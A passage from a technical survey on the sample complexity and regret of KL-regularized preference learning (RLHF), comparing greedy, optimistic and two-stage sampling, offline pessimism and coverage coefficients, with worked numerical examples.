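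The drawback is that computing the bonus requires a search over pairs of candidate functions for every response the learner might generate. The bonus has a formula when rewards are linear, but Wu and colleagues point out that computing it for general reward models is often too demanding. The eluder dimension can also be very large for rich classes of functions.

The 2025 algorithm uses ratings, and Wang and colleagues construct versions that use comparisons instead and have the same kind of bound. They also show that the regret of the optimistic methods is at most √(d·T), up to logarithmic factors, however small β is.

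### Greedy sampling

Wu and colleagues remove the bonus. Their learner starts with the reference as its policy and repeats four steps:

1. Draw one response from the current policy and a second from the reference.
2. Ask a person which of the two is better.
3. Fit the reward estimate r̂ that makes all the choices so far most likely.
4. Replace the current policy with π_ref·exp(r̂/β)/Z.

The method is greedy because it uses the estimate without allowing for uncertainty. In ordinary bandits, a greedy learner can stop trying a good response after a few unlucky ratings. The density-ratio bound limits this risk because it guarantees each response at least exp(−1/β) times its reference probability. At β = 1 this fraction is about 37%, so the learner keeps exploring without a separate exploration step. At β = 0.1 it is only 0.0045%.

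Wang and colleagues use the ratio bound to prove a regret bound for ratings. The loss in round t is at most 1/β times the mean squared error of r̂ under an intermediate policy. The density ratio between any two policies derived from estimates between 0 and 1 is at most exp(2/β), because the ratio of the exponentials and the ratio of the normalizers are each at most exp(1/β). The error under the intermediate policy is therefore at most exp(2/β) times the error under each policy the learner has already used.

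The errors under the t − 1 earlier policies add up to at most the order of log(N·T), so their average is of order log(N·T)/(t − 1). Adding 1/(t − 1) over the rounds gives log T, and the total regret is at most of order

(1/β) · exp(2/β) · log T · log(N·T).

No eluder dimension appears in this bound, because every earlier round informs the learner about every response. The main theorem of Wu and colleagues for Bradley-Terry comparisons has a factor of exp(1/β)·d, but it focuses on the dependence on T. The full bound in their appendix is

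(4/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · d · log(N·T/δ),

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. Wang and colleagues replace d with log T and keep the exponential.

With pairwise comparisons, the exponent is smaller when one response in each pair comes from the reference. Let Δ = r̂ − r be the reward error. If the other response comes from any policy, the mean squared error in the pair's reward difference is at least Var_ref(Δ). The variance of Δ under an intermediate policy is at most exp(1/β)·Var_ref(Δ), so averaging over the earlier rounds as before gives a factor of exp(1/β) instead of exp(2/β). The bound for a learner that collects only reference responses has the same exponential factor, so the worst-case bound shows no benefit from learning online.

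Greedy sampling also works when no reward function explains people's choices, for example when they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The target is then an equilibrium policy of a game in which two policies compete to produce the preferred response, each with a KL penalty. This policy is proportional to the reference times exp(P/β), where P is the probability that a response beats one from the equilibrium policy. Since P lies between 0 and 1, the bound on the ratio of the policy to the reference still holds. Wu and colleagues' full regret bound for this case includes a term with exp(9/β)/β³. Wang and colleagues reduce the factor to exp(1/β)/β when the bound includes the eluder dimension, and to exp(3/β)/β when it does not.

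### Whether greedy sampling needs the exponential factor

Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary, and Wang and colleagues still proved only upper bounds in September 2026. Wang and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Lee and colleagues on greedy sampling, but its assumptions differ too much for a direct comparison.

Small examples show that greedy learners can need exponentially many rounds. Online DPO, which is also greedy, can fail for on the order of exp(1/(8β)) rounds in Xie and colleagues' two-response problem, where the reference model almost never generates the better response.

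With ratings, a greedy learner can get stuck even when the reference writes both responses equally often. Suppose A earns a rating of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, while B always earns 0.5. The learner starts with one rating of each. With probability 0.4, A's first rating is 0, and the learner then writes A with probability only 1/(1 + exp(0.5/β)). The next rating of A then takes an average of 149 rounds at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 rounds at β = 0.05. At β = 0.05, each of these rounds loses 0.106 in J, or about 2,300 over the average wait.

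A bonus would make the learner try A again much sooner. So would sampling the second response from the reference model, since A would then appear in at least half of the pairs. There is still a wide gap between the exponents that the examples show are necessary and those in the upper bounds.

The simulations by Wu and colleagues used five-dimensional prompts, six possible responses and five repetitions. At β = 1, regret grew at similar rates under greedy sampling and optimistic methods, and ended slightly higher under greedy sampling. Greedy sampling also converged at β = 1/2 and β = 1/3. The factor exp(1/β) is between 2.7 and 20 in these runs, so they provide little evidence about small β.

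Wang and colleagues tested a much wider range of β, from 2 down to 0.0005. Their problem had three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions, and they averaged 5,000-round runs over ten random seeds. Greedy sampling had substantially lower regret than UCB under strong and moderate regularization. As β fell, greedy sampling got stuck on poor responses and UCB came to have the lower regret.

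The two studies have conflicting results on which method is better near β = 1. They used different feedback and problems. The size of the bonus also matters, since a larger bonus than necessary wastes rounds on poor responses.

### The three algorithms compared

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. The two examples use ε = 0.01 and D² = d = 10, which is roughly right for a linear reward with ten features and a suitable reference. For UCB and greedy sampling, the sample size is the number of rounds until the average suboptimality falls to ε.

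| | Two-stage | KL-regularized UCB | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of responses | Reference, then one intermediate policy | Policy for the estimate plus a bonus | Policy for the plain estimate; with comparisons, the reference writes the second response |
| Policy updates | One during data collection | Every round | Every round |
| Coverage assumption | Finite D² at every response | None | None beyond bounded rewards |
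| Samples for suboptimality ε | D²/β² + 1/(β·ε) | d/(β·ε) | exp(2/β)/(β·ε) |
| Example, β = 1 | 110 | 1,000 | 740 |
| Example, β = 0.1 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| Main price | Strong assumption about the reference | Bonus that is hard to compute | Exponential growth in 1/β |

Once its log T factor is restored, the greedy bound is smaller than the UCB bound when exp(2/β)·log T is below the eluder dimension. For 5,000 rounds, the eluder dimension must exceed 63 at β = 1 and 4 billion at β = 0.1. Rich function classes can have very large eluder dimensions, so the greedy bound can still be smaller when the penalty is strong.

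### Better policies cover the optimum better

In two-stage sampling, the learner benefits from a policy that covers the optimal policy π* better than the reference does. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that, under a KL penalty, a policy's suboptimality limits how poorly it can cover π*.

Fix a prompt and let v(y) = π*(y)/π(y). The average of v over responses from π is one, so the average density ratio and the KL divergence take similar forms:

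E_π*[π*/π] − 1 = E_π[ (v − 1)² ],

KL(π‖π*) = E_π[ v − 1 − log v ].

Dividing the first expression in brackets by the second gives

κ(v) = (v − 1)²/(v − 1 − log v),

which increases with v. If π comes from a reward estimate with range R, then v is at most exp(2R/β). Since the suboptimality is β·KL(π‖π*), it follows that

E_π*[π*/π] ≤ 1 + κ( exp(2R/β) ) · ( J(π*) − J(π) )/β.

At β = R, κ is 9.3, so a policy with suboptimality 0.1·β has an average density ratio of at most 1.93. At β = R/10, κ is about 5 × 10⁸, and the suboptimality must be below about 2 × 10⁻⁹·β to guarantee an average ratio of at most 2. When β is small, the lemma is useful only for policies extremely close to optimal. A smaller bound on the largest ratio can help. After the first stage of two-stage sampling, v is at most e², so κ is at most 9.3 for any β.

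This relation does not hold without a KL penalty. For example, a policy that always produces the second-best response may lose only 0.01 in reward, even though it never produces the best one.

Huang and colleagues use the lemma to reuse existing reward models, such as one trained for another language. Each reward model has its own optimal policy, and their learner collects data with the policy that has the highest estimated J. Since a sufficiently high J guarantees coverage, following a good policy also helps the learner explore.

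The same idea applies to the learner's own data. An offline algorithm trains a new policy on everything the online learner has collected. As the online policies improve, their coverage improves, and the new policy's error eventually falls without depending on the eluder dimension or a similar measure, though still at the slow rate of 1/√T.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) makes a related argument for online DPO without a bonus. If all comparisons come from a fixed reference, the error falls only as √(C/n). An online learner can use a first batch of about C comparisons to find a policy with better coverage, then draw the next batch from that policy. As with two-stage sampling, poor initial coverage mainly increases the number of comparisons needed at the start. The first batch can still be very large, since C can be nearly as large as exp(R/β).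 This is consistent with the example by Xie and colleagues.

### Two different exponential factors

The full bound by Wu and colleagues for Bradley-Terry comparisons contains the factor exp(2/β + 1). The 2/β comes from density ratios between policies, and the 1 comes from the Bradley-Terry curve and would remain even if the learner had perfect coverage. For rewards with range R, the corresponding factors grow as exp(2R/β) and roughly exp(R).

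The second factor arises because comparisons reveal probabilities, and the learner has to convert them into rewards. At a reward difference of z, the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve is σ′(z) = σ(z)·(1 − σ(z)), which is close to exp(−z) for large z. A small error P̂ − P in the estimated probability therefore becomes an error of about

(P̂ − P)/σ′(z)

in the estimated reward difference. The table compares the worst-case multiplier 1/σ′(R) with the bound on the density ratio.

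| R | β | exp(R/β), coverage of the optimum | 1/σ′(R), conversion of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 22,026 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 22,028 |
| 10 | 1 | 22,026 | 22,028 |

A stronger penalty reduces only the first factor, and using ratings removes only the second. The exp(R) term is easy to overlook in papers that set R to 1, because they can treat it as a constant.

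In practice, the size of the second factor depends on which responses people compare. Suppose the learner wants to distinguish the best response from one whose reward is lower by 1. If people compare each of them with a weak response whose reward is 9 below the best, the two good responses win 99.988% and 99.966% of the time. This difference is so small that it takes about 10,000 comparisons of each to exceed the typical sampling error. If people compare the two good responses directly, the best one wins 73% of the time, and about five comparisons are enough.

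When greedy sampling learns from comparisons, drawing the second response from the reference model ensures that the data keeps covering the responses the reference produces. But once the policy is much better than the reference, its responses nearly always win, so the comparisons provide little information about which of the policy's responses is best.

### Comparing against better responses

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* removes the exponential dependence on R by gradually improving the second response in each pair. Its algorithm, SE-POPO, runs in about R stages. Within a stage, the first response comes from the current policy and the second from a fixed sampler. This sampler is the reference model in the first stage and the previous stage's final policy in each later stage.

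Within each stage, the learner explores by giving a bonus to policies that might often beat the sampler. Earlier algorithms gave a bonus for high estimated reward, which is hard to infer from comparisons that one response nearly always wins. The win probability is easier to learn because the comparisons measure it directly.

The proof relies on a way to turn win probabilities back into rewards. Let y* be the best response, y the learner's response and y′ the sampler's. If the reward of y exceeds that of y′ by at most 1, then

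r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20·R·[ P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′) ].

The multiplier is linear in R instead of exponential. The sampler is at first too weak to meet the condition, but the learner can still find a policy with clearly higher reward. Each stage therefore raises the sampler's reward by a constant amount, until the sampler is good enough for the inequality to apply.

For win probabilities that are linear in d features, the algorithm needs on the order of

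d·R⁷·log N/ε²

comparisons, up to logarithms. The regret bound for exploratory preference optimization (XPO), as Huang and colleagues restate it, implies a factor of R²·exp(4R) instead. At R = 5, R⁷ is about 78,000 and R²·exp(4R) is about 12 billion.

This result cannot be combined with the fast rate for J. It measures the loss in raw reward, requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T, and has the slow rate of 1/ε². It also assumes that the policy with the highest raw reward has a bounded KL divergence from the reference.

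The paper tests SE-POPO on a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, using a simplified exploration bonus that omits a term requiring slow sampling during each update. After three rounds of training, SE-POPO's win rate on held-out prompts was 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for iterative DPO, which has no exploration bonus. Their length-controlled scores on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark were 40.1, 38.2 and 36.1, respectively. The differences on held-out prompts are small, and the results have no error bars.

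A separate experiment with iterative DPO supports the argument about the second response more directly. After two rounds, the win rate was about 87% whether the second response came from the current policy or from the reference. After three rounds, it was 91.2% with the current policy and 89.4% with the reference. The average rewards after three rounds seem to differ more, at −0.02 with the current policy and −2.63 with the reference. The paper's table lists these two rewards the other way round, apparently by mistake, judging by the paper's text and its main results for iterative DPO.

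## How much data is needed under strong and weak regularization

A learner with a fixed dataset from the reference model has few ratings of responses that the reference rarely produces. Theorists now know almost exactly how much data such a learner needs for problems with S prompts and A possible responses to each. In the worst case, its loss in J falls as 1/√n until it is about β, then as 1/n.

### Pessimism on a fixed dataset

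If a rare response happens to get two or three lucky ratings, its estimated reward is too high, and the factor exp(r̂/β) can turn this error into a large share of the learned policy. An online learner would soon collect more ratings of that response and correct the estimate. For the offline case, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits under Single-Policy Concentrability*, subtract an allowance for uncertainty from every estimated reward. They later retitled the paper *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*. Their algorithm is KL-PCB, for KL-regularized pessimistic contextual bandits. Ji and colleagues simplify it for the case where the rewards of different responses are unrelated:

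1. Count the ratings N(x,y) of each response y to each prompt x.
2. Average the ratings of each response to get r̄(x,y), and compute the penalty b(x,y) = √( 4·log(2SA/δ) / N(x,y) ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure.
3. Set r̂ = r̄ − b. For a response without ratings, use an average of 0 and a penalty of 1.
4. Output the policy π̂ ∝ π_ref·exp(r̂/β).

This example uses the four answers about the blue sky, 10,000 rated responses from the reference and δ = 0.05. We assume the average ratings equal the true rewards, so any loss comes from the penalties alone. At β = 0.2, the result is as follows.

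| Answer | Ratings | True reward | Penalty | r̂ | π̂ | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects the sea | 7,000 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.269 | 0.177 |
| Bounces off the air | 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.273 | 0.227 |
| Blue scatters more | 900 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.429 | 0.458 |
| Scattering, and why not violet | 100 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.029 | 0.138 |

The best answer has the fewest ratings and the largest penalty, so its probability falls well below its optimal value. The loss in J is 0.018, which still leaves 88% of the possible improvement over the reference. With a million rated responses, the penalties would be ten times smaller and the loss about 0.0003.

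### Why covering the optimal policy is enough

With high probability, every average rating is within b of the true reward. The error Δ = r̂ − r then lies between −2b and 0 everywhere. Nobody has data from the policies π_s between π* and π̂, but for an estimate that is never too high, the mean squared error is largest under π*. The reason is that its derivative along the path is

d/ds E_π_s[Δ²] = Cov_π_s( Δ², Δ )/β.

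This is at most zero, because Δ² is largest where Δ is smallest. Hence

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π*[Δ²]/(2β) ≤ (2/β)·E_π*[b²].

Since b² is proportional to 1/N, it remains to average 1/N over responses from π*. Let q(x) be the frequency of prompt x. A response then has about n·q(x)·π_ref(y|x) ratings, and

E_π*[1/N] ≈ Σ q(x)·π*(y|x) / ( n·q(x)·π_ref(y|x) ) = (1/n) · Σ π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ SAC/n.

The sums run over all prompts and responses. The prompt frequencies cancel because a prompt that appears one-tenth as often gets one-tenth as many ratings but also has one-tenth the weight in the average loss. Up to logarithmic factors, the loss is at most of order SAC/(β·n), or ηSAC/n with η = 1/β.

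The proof only requires the reference to cover π*. Without the subtraction, Wu and colleagues' bound for a fixed dataset has a factor of exp(1/β) in place of the pessimistic bound's coverage coefficient.

The data must also cover π*, as a problem with two responses shows. Suppose the reference writes response B with probability p, and B's reward exceeds the other's by about β·log((1 − p)/p). The optimal policy then gives each response probability ½, so C = 1/(2p). The learner does not know whether B's true reward is slightly higher or slightly lower than this, by an amount g. It has about n·p ratings of B, and if the noise has standard deviation 1, it cannot reliably detect an offset of g = 1/√(n·p). Guessing the wrong sign is an error of 2g on a response with probability ½, whose variance is g². The loss is therefore about

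g²/(2β) = 1/(2β·n·p) = C/(β·n).

With β = 0.1, p = 0.01 and a million responses, C is 50, g is 0.01 and the loss from a wrong guess is 0.0005. If the reference model instead produced B once in 10,000 responses, C would be 5,000, and the learner would need 100 million responses for the same accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind, proportional to C, for problems with many prompts and two responses to each. They therefore call single-policy coverage both necessary and sufficient for the fast rate. A later paper by Zhao, Ji and colleagues, *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, extends fast rates to training with the penalty KL(π_ref‖π), which swaps the two policies.

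### Density ratios and the number of rewards to estimate

The 2025 upper and lower bounds use different measures of coverage. For a class of N candidate reward functions, the upper bound is of order D²_π*·log N/(β·n), where D²_π* is the average reward-error coverage under π*. The lower bound has C in place of D²_π*. When rewards are unrelated, D²_π* is the sum of π*/π_ref over all prompts and responses. C is the largest term in this sum, but the sum also grows with the number of responses whose ratio is large.

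Ji and colleagues give a family of examples in which this difference is as large as possible. In one example, with β = 0.1, a common response has reference probability 0.95 and reward 0.71, while nine rare responses share the remaining 5% and each have reward 1. The optimal policy gives the nine rare responses a total probability of one half, so each has a density ratio of 10. The sum is 90.5, close to its limit of AC = 100. If a single response had the whole 5% and reward 1, C would still be 10, but the sum would be only 10.5. With nine responses, the learner has to estimate nine rewards instead of one, with a ninth as many ratings for each.

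If rewards are unrelated across prompts and responses, log N is of order SA up to logarithms, because the class has one free number for each prompt-response pair. The 2025 upper bound is then S²A²C/(β·n), while the lower bound is SC/(β·n). With 100 prompts and ten responses to each, the upper bound is 10,000 times larger. Most of the excess comes from the penalty, which must cover errors across the whole function class at once. Ji and colleagues use separate penalties, which reduces the upper bound by a factor of SA, or 1,000 here. They also raise the lower bound by a factor of A, or ten, so the two bounds match up to logarithms.

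The match applies only when each reward is a separate unknown, so it is of little direct use for whole texts, of which there are astronomically many. If a mathematics problem has a million different correct solutions and the reference produces a correct one 20% of the time, C is at most 5, but the sum of ratios can be close to 5 million. A reward model that recognizes correct solutions by features they share needs far less data. For such models, a small D²_π* gives a much better guarantee, but Ji and colleagues leave the exact amount of data for linear and more general rewards to future work.

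### Where the slow rate ends

Pessimism also gives a bound that does not use the curvature of the KL penalty. Because r̂ never exceeds r, the older linear argument bounds the loss by the average of r − r̂ under π*, which is at most 2·E_π*[b]. Since E_π*[b] is at most √(E_π*[b²]), this bound is of order √(SAC/n).

Up to logarithms and constants, the loss is therefore at most the smaller of

SAC/(β·n) and √(SAC/n).

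The fast and slow rates are equal when β = √(SAC/n), or η² = n/(SAC), and both then equal β. The fast rate applies for larger β and the slow rate for smaller β. Ji and colleagues' conference abstract states the result as a sample size. In that form, the learner needs SAC/(β·ε) ratings when the target ε is below β and SAC/ε² when it is above.

Whether a given β counts as strong or weak regularization therefore depends on the amount of data. The table uses 100 prompts with ten responses each, C = 10 and β = 0.1.

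| Ratings n | √(SAC/n) | SAC/(β·n) | Smaller bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.32 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| 1 million | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 million | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 100 million | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

At n = 100,000 ratings, the penalty gives no statistical advantage. From one million ratings onward, a tenfold increase in data reduces the bound tenfold instead of about threefold.

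Ji and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case by more than a factor of order log A at the fast rate or √(log A) at the slow rate. Their fast-rate theorem applies to β below about 0.36. Near the point where the rate changes, the upper and lower bounds are both of order β, up to logarithmic factors. With fewer than about 10·SAC·log A ratings (about 230,000 in the example), there is a problem on which every algorithm has a loss of at least order 1/log A.

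### Hard problems for the fast rate

To prove a lower bound, theorists construct a set of problems that produce nearly the same data but have different optimal policies. Any algorithm must then do badly on at least one of them. Zhao and colleagues did this in 2024 with M equally frequent prompts and two responses to each. One response to each prompt earns ½ + c on average and the other earns ½, and the learner has to find out which is which. Telling them apart takes about 1/c² ratings per prompt, or M/c² in total. If c is small compared with β, a wrong choice costs about c²/β, and if c is large, it costs about c. Setting this cost equal to ε gives a lower bound of order

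min{ log N/(β·ε), log N/ε² },

where N = 2^M, so log N is proportional to the number of prompts. For M = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, c is 0.01, and the learner needs on the order of a million ratings. The bound holds for ratings and for Bradley-Terry comparisons, provided β is below ¼ and ε below 1/256. It shows that the 1/(β·ε) rate cannot improve in general, but it contains no coverage coefficient.

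To show correctly how the amount of data needed depends on the number of responses, an example must have many responses whose rewards are uncertain. Suppose a prompt has 100 responses that the reference writes equally often. Fifty have reward ½, and each of the others has reward ½ + g or ½ − g, independently of the rest. With 10,000 ratings, each response has about 100, so if the noise has standard deviation 1, each average has a standard error of 0.1. If g is also 0.1, a learner that picks the likelier value for each uncertain response gets about 16% of them wrong, or eight out of fifty.

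At β = 0.5, every good policy stays close to the reference and gives each response about 1% of its probability. One wrong value is an error of 0.2 on 1% of the probability and causes a loss of about 0.0004, so eight of them cause a loss of about 0.003. If the amount of data n quadruples and g halves, the number of mistakes stays the same but each one causes a quarter of the loss, so the total loss falls as 1/n.

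A construction with a single uncertain response would leave out most of this loss. The penalty keeps the policy spread over all 100 responses, so a mistake about one of them affects only 1% of its probability. The losses from uncertain responses add up, so with A of them the total is of order A/(β·n) instead of 1/(β·n).

To obtain the factor C, Ji and colleagues give the uncertain responses a total reference probability of 1/C and assign the rest to one common response. Each uncertain response then receives 1/C as many ratings. Repeating the construction over S prompts gives the full bound of SAC/(β·n), up to a logarithmic factor.

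### Tied optima at the slow rate

When β is small, a learner needs to find only one of the best responses, because the penalty for concentrating on it is negligible. The usual hard problem has a single best response that the learner can't distinguish from the others. Under a uniform reference, the optimal policy approaches always giving this response, and C approaches A. The lower bound of √(C/n) therefore approaches √(A/n). Adding more responses raises C along with A, so this problem can't produce the extra factor of √A in the upper bound.

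Ji and colleagues solve this by using tied optima. Suppose k of the A responses are suboptimal and the other A − k are equally good. As β shrinks, the KL-regularized optimum spreads its probability evenly over all the best responses, so

C = A/(A − k).

Without a penalty, a policy that always gives the same best response would also be optimal, and its ratio would be A no matter how many responses tied for best.

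Ties keep C small, but they also make the problem easier because more choices are correct. If the best responses are better by about √(A/n), the data barely distinguish them from the others, and in the worst case the learner picks a suboptimal response with probability of order k/A. Its loss is then of order

(k/A)·√(A/n) = k/√(A·n).

The table compares this loss with the upper bound √(AC/n) for 300 responses, leaving out constants and logarithms.

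| Suboptimal responses k | C | Loss × √n | Upper bound × √n | Loss as a share of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 5.8 | 21 | 27% |
| 200 | 3 | 11.5 | 30 | 38% |
| 299 | 300 | 17.3 | 300 | 6% |

The share is largest when two thirds of the responses are suboptimal. In that case, C is 3, and the loss is within a constant factor of √(AC/n) for any A. To get larger values of C, Ji and colleagues again change the reference so that it generates these responses less often.

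The proof compares pairs of problems that differ by a swap of one best response and one suboptimal response. Since the two problems in a pair produce similar datasets, an algorithm that often picks a response when it is among the best must pick it almost as often when it is suboptimal. Averaging over all such swaps shows that, on at least one problem, the algorithm picks a suboptimal response with probability at least of order k/A.

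This argument also applies to ordinary bandits without a KL penalty. Under a uniform reference policy, choosing the response with the highest average rating has an expected loss of at most 16·k·√(log A/(A·n)), which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. If only k = 30 of the A = 300 responses are suboptimal, k/√(A·n) is ten times smaller than the usual rate of √(A/n). The result does not cover other reference policies.

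### An exponential coverage coefficient

The density-ratio bound keeps C below exp(1/β) for rewards between 0 and 1, but the sample size is still proportional to C. In the two-response problem, the optimal policy writes B half the time if B's reward advantage is only β·log((1 − p)/p). This advantage fits within a reward range of 1 even when p is close to exp(−1/β), where C is about half of exp(1/β).

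The general lower bounds leave more room between the rewards, so they hold only for smaller values of C. The fast-rate theorem of Ji and colleagues and the earlier one by Zhao and colleagues both allow C up to exp(1/(4β)), while the slow-rate theorem allows C up to exp(1/(2β)).

| β | Guarantee, exp(1/β) | Largest C in the fast-rate theorem | Largest C in the slow-rate theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
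| 0.1 | 22,026 | 12 | 148 |
| 0.05 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 148 | 22,026 |
| 0.02 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 268,000 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ |

A learner with a fixed dataset can therefore need exponentially many samples in 1/β, even though the reference formally covers the optimal policy. This happens only if the reference assigns low probability to the set of best responses, A*, because C is also at most 1/π_ref(A*).

### Regret with K responses

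An online learner can avoid the factor C by collecting ratings of the responses it needs. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* studies a single prompt with K possible responses and unrelated rewards. The learner uses a version of KL-regularized UCB, which adds a bonus to each estimate instead of subtracting a penalty. Its regret over T rounds is at most of order

(K/β)·log²T if β ≥ √(K/T), and √(K·T·log T) if β is smaller.

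The change occurs at η = √(T/K). The general bound for optimistic sampling would be K²·log²T/β here, since the eluder dimension and log N each contribute a factor of K.

The improved proof bounds the regret by 1/β times a sum of 1/N, where N is the number of earlier ratings of a response. For the responses the learner actually draws, this sum is at most of order K·log T. But the loss in each round is an average over all the responses the policy might have drawn, so the regret bound depends on X, the sum of these averages of 1/N. A standard argument bounds the difference between the two sums only by √T, which is too large to give the fast rate. The paper instead shows that the difference is at most about √X. Then X ≤ K·log T + √X, apart from constants and smaller terms, so X is also of order K·log T. Making the bound hold with high probability adds the second logarithm.

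For K = 10 and T = 100,000, √(T/K) is 100, so the change comes at β = 0.01. Without logarithms, the regret bound is 10 at β = 1, 100 at β = 0.1 and 1,000 at β = 0.01. For smaller β it stays at √(KT) = 1,000. These figures are only rough, because log²T is about 133. With the logarithms included, the two upper bounds would meet at β ≈ 0.4.

The lower bounds are of order √(KT) under weak regularization and (K/β)·log(β²·T/K) under strong regularization. The proof for the strong case again needs many uncertain responses, and it also has to work in every round. In round t, the learner can't detect reward differences of about √(K/t), and it loses at least order K/(β·t). Summing 1/t over the rounds gives the logarithm. The undetectable difference shrinks over time but the rewards have to stay fixed, so the proof draws them uniformly from an interval, which contains pairs of values at every distance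 needed. A factor of log T still separates the upper and lower bounds, and the paper conjectures that it comes mainly from requiring the upper bound to hold with high probability in all rounds.

Simulations with four responses and a million rounds show the change of regime. Without a penalty, the worst regret over the tested reward gaps grew as √T after the first hundred rounds. With a penalty, growth slowed over time, more clearly for larger β. The formula T = K/β² places the change at about 100 rounds for β = 0.2, 1,600 for β = 0.05, 40,000 for β = 0.01 and one million for β = 0.002.

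Online data help most when the reference covers the optimum poorly. For example, suppose there are A = K = 10 responses to one prompt, with β = 0.02, ε = 0.001 and C = 268,000, the largest value in the offline fast-rate theorem. Up to constants and logarithms, the offline learner needs AC/(β·ε), or about 130 billion ratings, while the online learner needs K/(β·ε), or 500,000.

### From the regularized objective to raw reward

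A learner can have low regret on J and still earn poor raw reward. On a problem that the reference solves once in a hundred tries, the optimal policy at β = 0.2 succeeds 60% of the time. A learner that used this policy for 100,000 rounds would have no regret on J but would give about 40,000 wrong responses. To get high raw reward, it would have to lower β, which in general brings back the slow rate.

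Write ρ for π_ref(A*), and suppose a learned policy π̂ has suboptimality at most ε₁. Its raw reward is at least J(π̂), because the penalty is never negative, and the optimal value J(π*) is at least r_max − β·log(1/ρ). Therefore

r_max − E_π̂[r] ≤ ε₁ + β·log(1/ρ).

To keep the total shortfall below ε, the learner can allow ε/2 for each term, which means setting β = ε/(2·log(1/ρ)). The fast-rate sample size then becomes

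SAC/(β·ε₁) = 4·SAC·log(1/ρ)/ε².

The table shows the dependence on ε for ρ = 0.01, leaving out SAC and the logarithmic factors from the learning bounds.

| Raw-reward target ε | β | Fast-rate formula, 1/(β·ε₁) | Slow-rate formula, 1/ε₁² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 1,842 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 0.0011 | 184,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.00011 | 18.4 million | 4 million |

The slow-rate formula gives the smaller number in every row because β is now below ε₁. In this weakly regularized regime, the KL penalty no longer reduces the amount of data the learner needs. C is at most 1/ρ however small β gets, but the sample size remains of order 1/ε². Zhao and colleagues note the same order for learning for raw reward.

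Choosing β more carefully cannot avoid this in general. Suppose there are two responses, and the reference gives probability ρ to the better one, whose reward is higher by β·log((1 − ρ)/ρ). The optimal policy gives each response probability ½, so it loses half of this difference in raw reward, even if the learner knows all the rewards exactly. With ρ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the loss is 0.23. Guaranteeing a loss of at most ε for every problem with this ρ therefore requires β to be at most 2ε/log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is about four times the value in the table.

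The requirement is weaker when the best responses beat all others by a known, fixed margin. The probability π* gives to other responses then shrinks exponentially in 1/β, so β only has to fall in proportion to 1/log(1/(ρ·ε)) as ε shrinks. The sample size needed for raw reward therefore grows as 1/ε, up to logarithms, with a constant that increases as the margin gets smaller. For right-or-wrong rewards, the margin is 1. With ρ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, π*'s failure rate is below ε at β = 0.08, while the general formula gives β ≈ 0.0001.

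## Coverage over many steps, with and without random transitions

A language model chooses the tokens of a response one at a time. An agent also receives text it did not write, such as a user's reply or a program's output. The bound on the density ratio carries over unchanged if the model writes without interruption, but if random transitions occur between its choices, the bound fails and only a weaker guarantee holds.

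### A text as one long response

Let the state s_h be the prompt and the tokens so far, and let the action a_h be the next token. Appending the token gives the next state, so the transition is deterministic. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the log ratio of the text is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. Penalizing every token is then the same as penalizing the whole text, and the one-step bound applies with R as the range of the total reward.

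A proof that goes step by step shows what changes under random transitions. Write V*(s) for the best regularized value still achievable from state s, and Q*(s,a) for the value after choosing a:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + V*(next state), V*(s) = β·log E_ref[ exp( Q*(s,a)/β ) ].

At each step, the optimal policy reweights the reference by exp(Q*/β), and the normalizer is exp(V*/β). Hence

β·log[ π*(a_h|s_h) / π_ref(a_h|s_h) ] = r_h + V*(s_{h+1}) − V*(s_h).

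When we add this up over H steps, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The value after the last step is zero, so the density ratio L of the whole text satisfies

β·log L = r_1 + … + r_H − V*(s_1).

V*(s_1) is at least the smallest possible total reward, so L is at most exp(R/β). If each step has a reward between 0 and 1, the bound is exp(H/β). If the only reward is a final one between 0 and 1, the bound is exp(1/β) for a text of any length.

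For example, suppose a text has three tokens, the reference chooses the right one half the time at each step, and only a fully correct text earns a reward of 1. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy makes the three right tokens 1.95, 1.97 and 1.99 times as likely as the reference does, which makes the correct text 7.64 times as likely. The bound on this last ratio is e^(1/β) = e^5 ≈ 148.

The sum also implies that the total reward minus β·log L equals V*(s_1) for every text. In the example, it is 0.593 for both correct and incorrect texts. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) uses this fact to explain how developers can train on responses from an older policy. The classical correction weights each response by a product of token ratios, whose variance typically grows exponentially with length. With a KL penalty, developers can instead take each response's regularized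 return and subtract the average for responses to the same prompt. At the optimum, this difference is zero for every response, so the update leaves the optimal policy unchanged without any weights.

### Coverage as a limit on computation

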